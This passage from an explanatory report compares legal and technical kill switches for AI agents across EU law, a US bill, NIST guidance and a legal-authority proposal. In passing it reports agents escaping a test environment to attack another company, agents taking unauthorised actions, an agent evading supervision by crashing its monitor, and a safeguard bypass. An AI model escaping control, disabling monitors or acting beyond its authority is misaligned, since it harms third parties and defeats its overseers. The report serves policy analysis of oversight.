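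A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to have their own kill function and to cancel a member's orders on request, so the venue receiving the orders has to help stop them. The AI laws and bills below put no similar duty on companies that receive an agent's requests, such as the shop's payment provider.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, or as a safety component in products like lifts. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must ensure that the person overseeing the system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a bank's agent that decides on loans would be.

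The duty was originally set to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply yet.

Before selling a system, the provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use, as Perez describes. Article 9 also requires the provider to test that the system meets the Act's requirements, using metrics the provider has defined in advance. For most of the listed uses, the provider then certifies its own compliance. The bank's supplier could therefore define success as ending the agent's process within five seconds, and pass even if a helper kept approving loans.

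The Act sets no time limit for the stop and does not define a safe state. Perez points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which part of the system someone stopped and what they preserved. An introductory passage of the Act, not binding in itself, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An effect gate fits that description better than a stop message does.

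A company deploying a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities. The provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or less in the most serious cases. National authorities can require the withdrawal of a dangerous system, and the European Commission can require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. But the authorities cannot use the stop button themselves, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

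### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover only companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. These measures act only on the model or access to it, so the shop's payment key would stay valid and refunds already queued could still go out.

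The Secretary could order any of these measures after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a loss of control. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill requires these steps "as soon as practicable" and sets no deadline for the stop.

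The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the company's technical data. These checks provide stronger evidence than self-certification, but they happen only after an order. The bill requires no drill beforehand, so the first full test could happen during the emergency. It also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could let a company whose switch failed in an emergency avoid the penalty for disobeying an order, up to $20 million a day, by repairing the switch within that time.

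The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It is unclear whether this excludes the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define other structured testing. Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's author, cited hacks by rogue agents as a reason to pass it this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

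Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Perez's survey, dated 4 October, lists it among the proposals that had not become law. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, though that deadline does not apply to stopping an agent.

### The practices of 16 October

In October, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They refer to AI as "super intelligence", as an executive order requires of agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

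According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, and design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find weaknesses in them. Organisations should also hold drills and bring in independent auditors. When an agent misbehaves, they should automatically shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent has accessed. The summary does not define "rapidly" in seconds or give a pass mark for the drills.

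The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. This applies the fail-closed principle to monitoring. Without such a policy, an agent could escape supervision by crashing its monitor.

Before restarting agents, an organisation should rebuild them from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' recorded actions. A replay alone might not have prevented OpenAI's restart on 7 July from failing, because the agents escaped again through different flaws.

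#### What the practices leave out

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, argues that NIST's practices overlook the organisations that agents may harm. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and by the author's count about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were outside the practices' main audience.

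The author also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but not identities. An identity record shows which account used which token at which service. At the shop, the record would show the refund agent's key being used on another firm's server, which the shop's network monitor would miss. The receiving service keeps this record, so the agent cannot easily alter it.

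The criticism of monitoring is convincing, although Mitiga sells security services and benefits if companies monitor more. The practices do cover credentials in incident response, but they ask a laboratory to revoke only those it controls. They also ask it to notify affected parties, but a notice can come too late to help. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

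NIST's own workshop report supports part of the criticism. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report found that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services, and that credential revocation needs more attention. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving agents but, according to MeriTalk, has set no deadlines.

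Even if the practices don't become law, the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and other alleged incidents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. A court may soon have to decide what precautions were adequate.

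### Ending an agent's legal authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal kill switch as part of a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would link each agent to a responsible person or company. Machine-readable contracts would define what the agent may do, and software at each participating company would check those terms before the agent acts. Revocation would end the agent's legal authority as well as its technical access.

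A legal declaration does not by itself block requests to another company's computer. The payment company's server checks only whether the key is valid, so it keeps making payments until someone disables the key.

The shop may also have to bear the cost of the 120 refunds issued during the payment company's ten-minute delay, if the common-law rule of apparent (or ostensible) authority applies. Under that rule, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and does not know that the authority has ended. The paper cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, in which a man's insanity ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who had no notice of it.

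AULA would send the revocation directly to the checking software at each company, which would refuse the agent once the message arrived or the credential expired. The revocation delay would remain, but the system would record when the legal authority ended and when each company began to refuse the agent. The contract could then decide who pays for anything the agent does between those times. If the payment company had to bear losses that occurred after it received notice, it would have a reason to act faster.

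The proposal works only between companies that adopt it, and legislation determines whether a register entry counts as notice to anyone else. Some contracts would provide a notice period or time to correct a breach before revocation takes effect. A three-day notice period would prevent an emergency stop, so the contract would need an exception that suspends the agent immediately. The proposal lists testing the design in practice among its open questions.

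### Time limits, tests and statements

| Text | Time limit for the stop | Test before an emergency | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation | "Immediately", with no figure | Yearly, at double the peak load | The firm's risk managers and senior management | Has applied since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Before sale, using the provider's own metrics | Usually the provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
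| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | Homeland Security, after an order | Not law as of October 2026 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | "Rapidly", with no figure | Drills, and checks before restart | Independent auditors, as a recommendation | Voluntary |

None of these texts limits the revocation delay or the number of residual effects. The AI Act comes closest to accepting the provider's own statement that the control exists, because the provider writes the documentation, chooses the metrics and usually approves the result. A provider can still test the control thoroughly, and customers can ask to see the test.

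Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities demand suspension. South Korean agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but so many agencies share the power that Perez doubts it would work in an emergency.

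The survey also lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. No instrument in the survey provides for stopping an agent at several of them at once, so a company can satisfy a rule about one place while the agent's work continues elsewhere.

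One document in the survey, Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022, does require developers to describe how they can turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. Microsoft wrote the standard for itself, and it sets no maximum delay. But a regulator could adopt the same requirement and have developers report the delay for each channel and the drills used to measure it.

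### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of giving the government power to order a stop argue that officials will intervene in an emergency anyway, using laws written for other purposes. For example, the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export-control measure. A dedicated law could define who may order a stop, what evidence they need and what right of appeal exists. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

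A second argument is that companies often decide for themselves whether they face an emergency. Under the AI Act, the deployer decides whether there is reason to suspend a system, even when doing so would cost it money. The people an agent harms may have no way to stop it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office adds that the American bill would let the government match its response to the severity of an incident, from slowing a system to shutting it down.

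The June order also illustrates the case against such a power. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the safeguard bypass behind the order was narrow, already known and had caused no demonstrated harm. Global access returned only after 19 days. Under the bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

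The bill's triggers are broad as well. A loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, however little damage results. The shop's 40 wrong refunds could arguably qualify. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent a national shutdown in response to 1,600 euros of damage, but the bill leaves what counts as proportionate largely to the Secretary's judgement.

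Perez's study of reported AI incidents found that missing legal authority was a more common obstacle to stopping a system than missing technology, except among agentic systems. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents under fixed rules, and Perez resolved some of the difficult cases. In 632 incidents, nobody stopped the system and no means of stopping it was available, although one was possible. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the study provides little evidence about agents like the shop's. The overall figure also depends on counting harms from content such as deepfakes as legal gaps.

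A power to order shutdowns is therefore most defensible when it comes with a duty to prove in advance that the shutdown works. Perez proposes emergency powers over computing infrastructure, access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators, and a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone can halt it. A law would also need conditions for ending a shutdown. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter to block the bypass, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no rule on when a company may restart its system.
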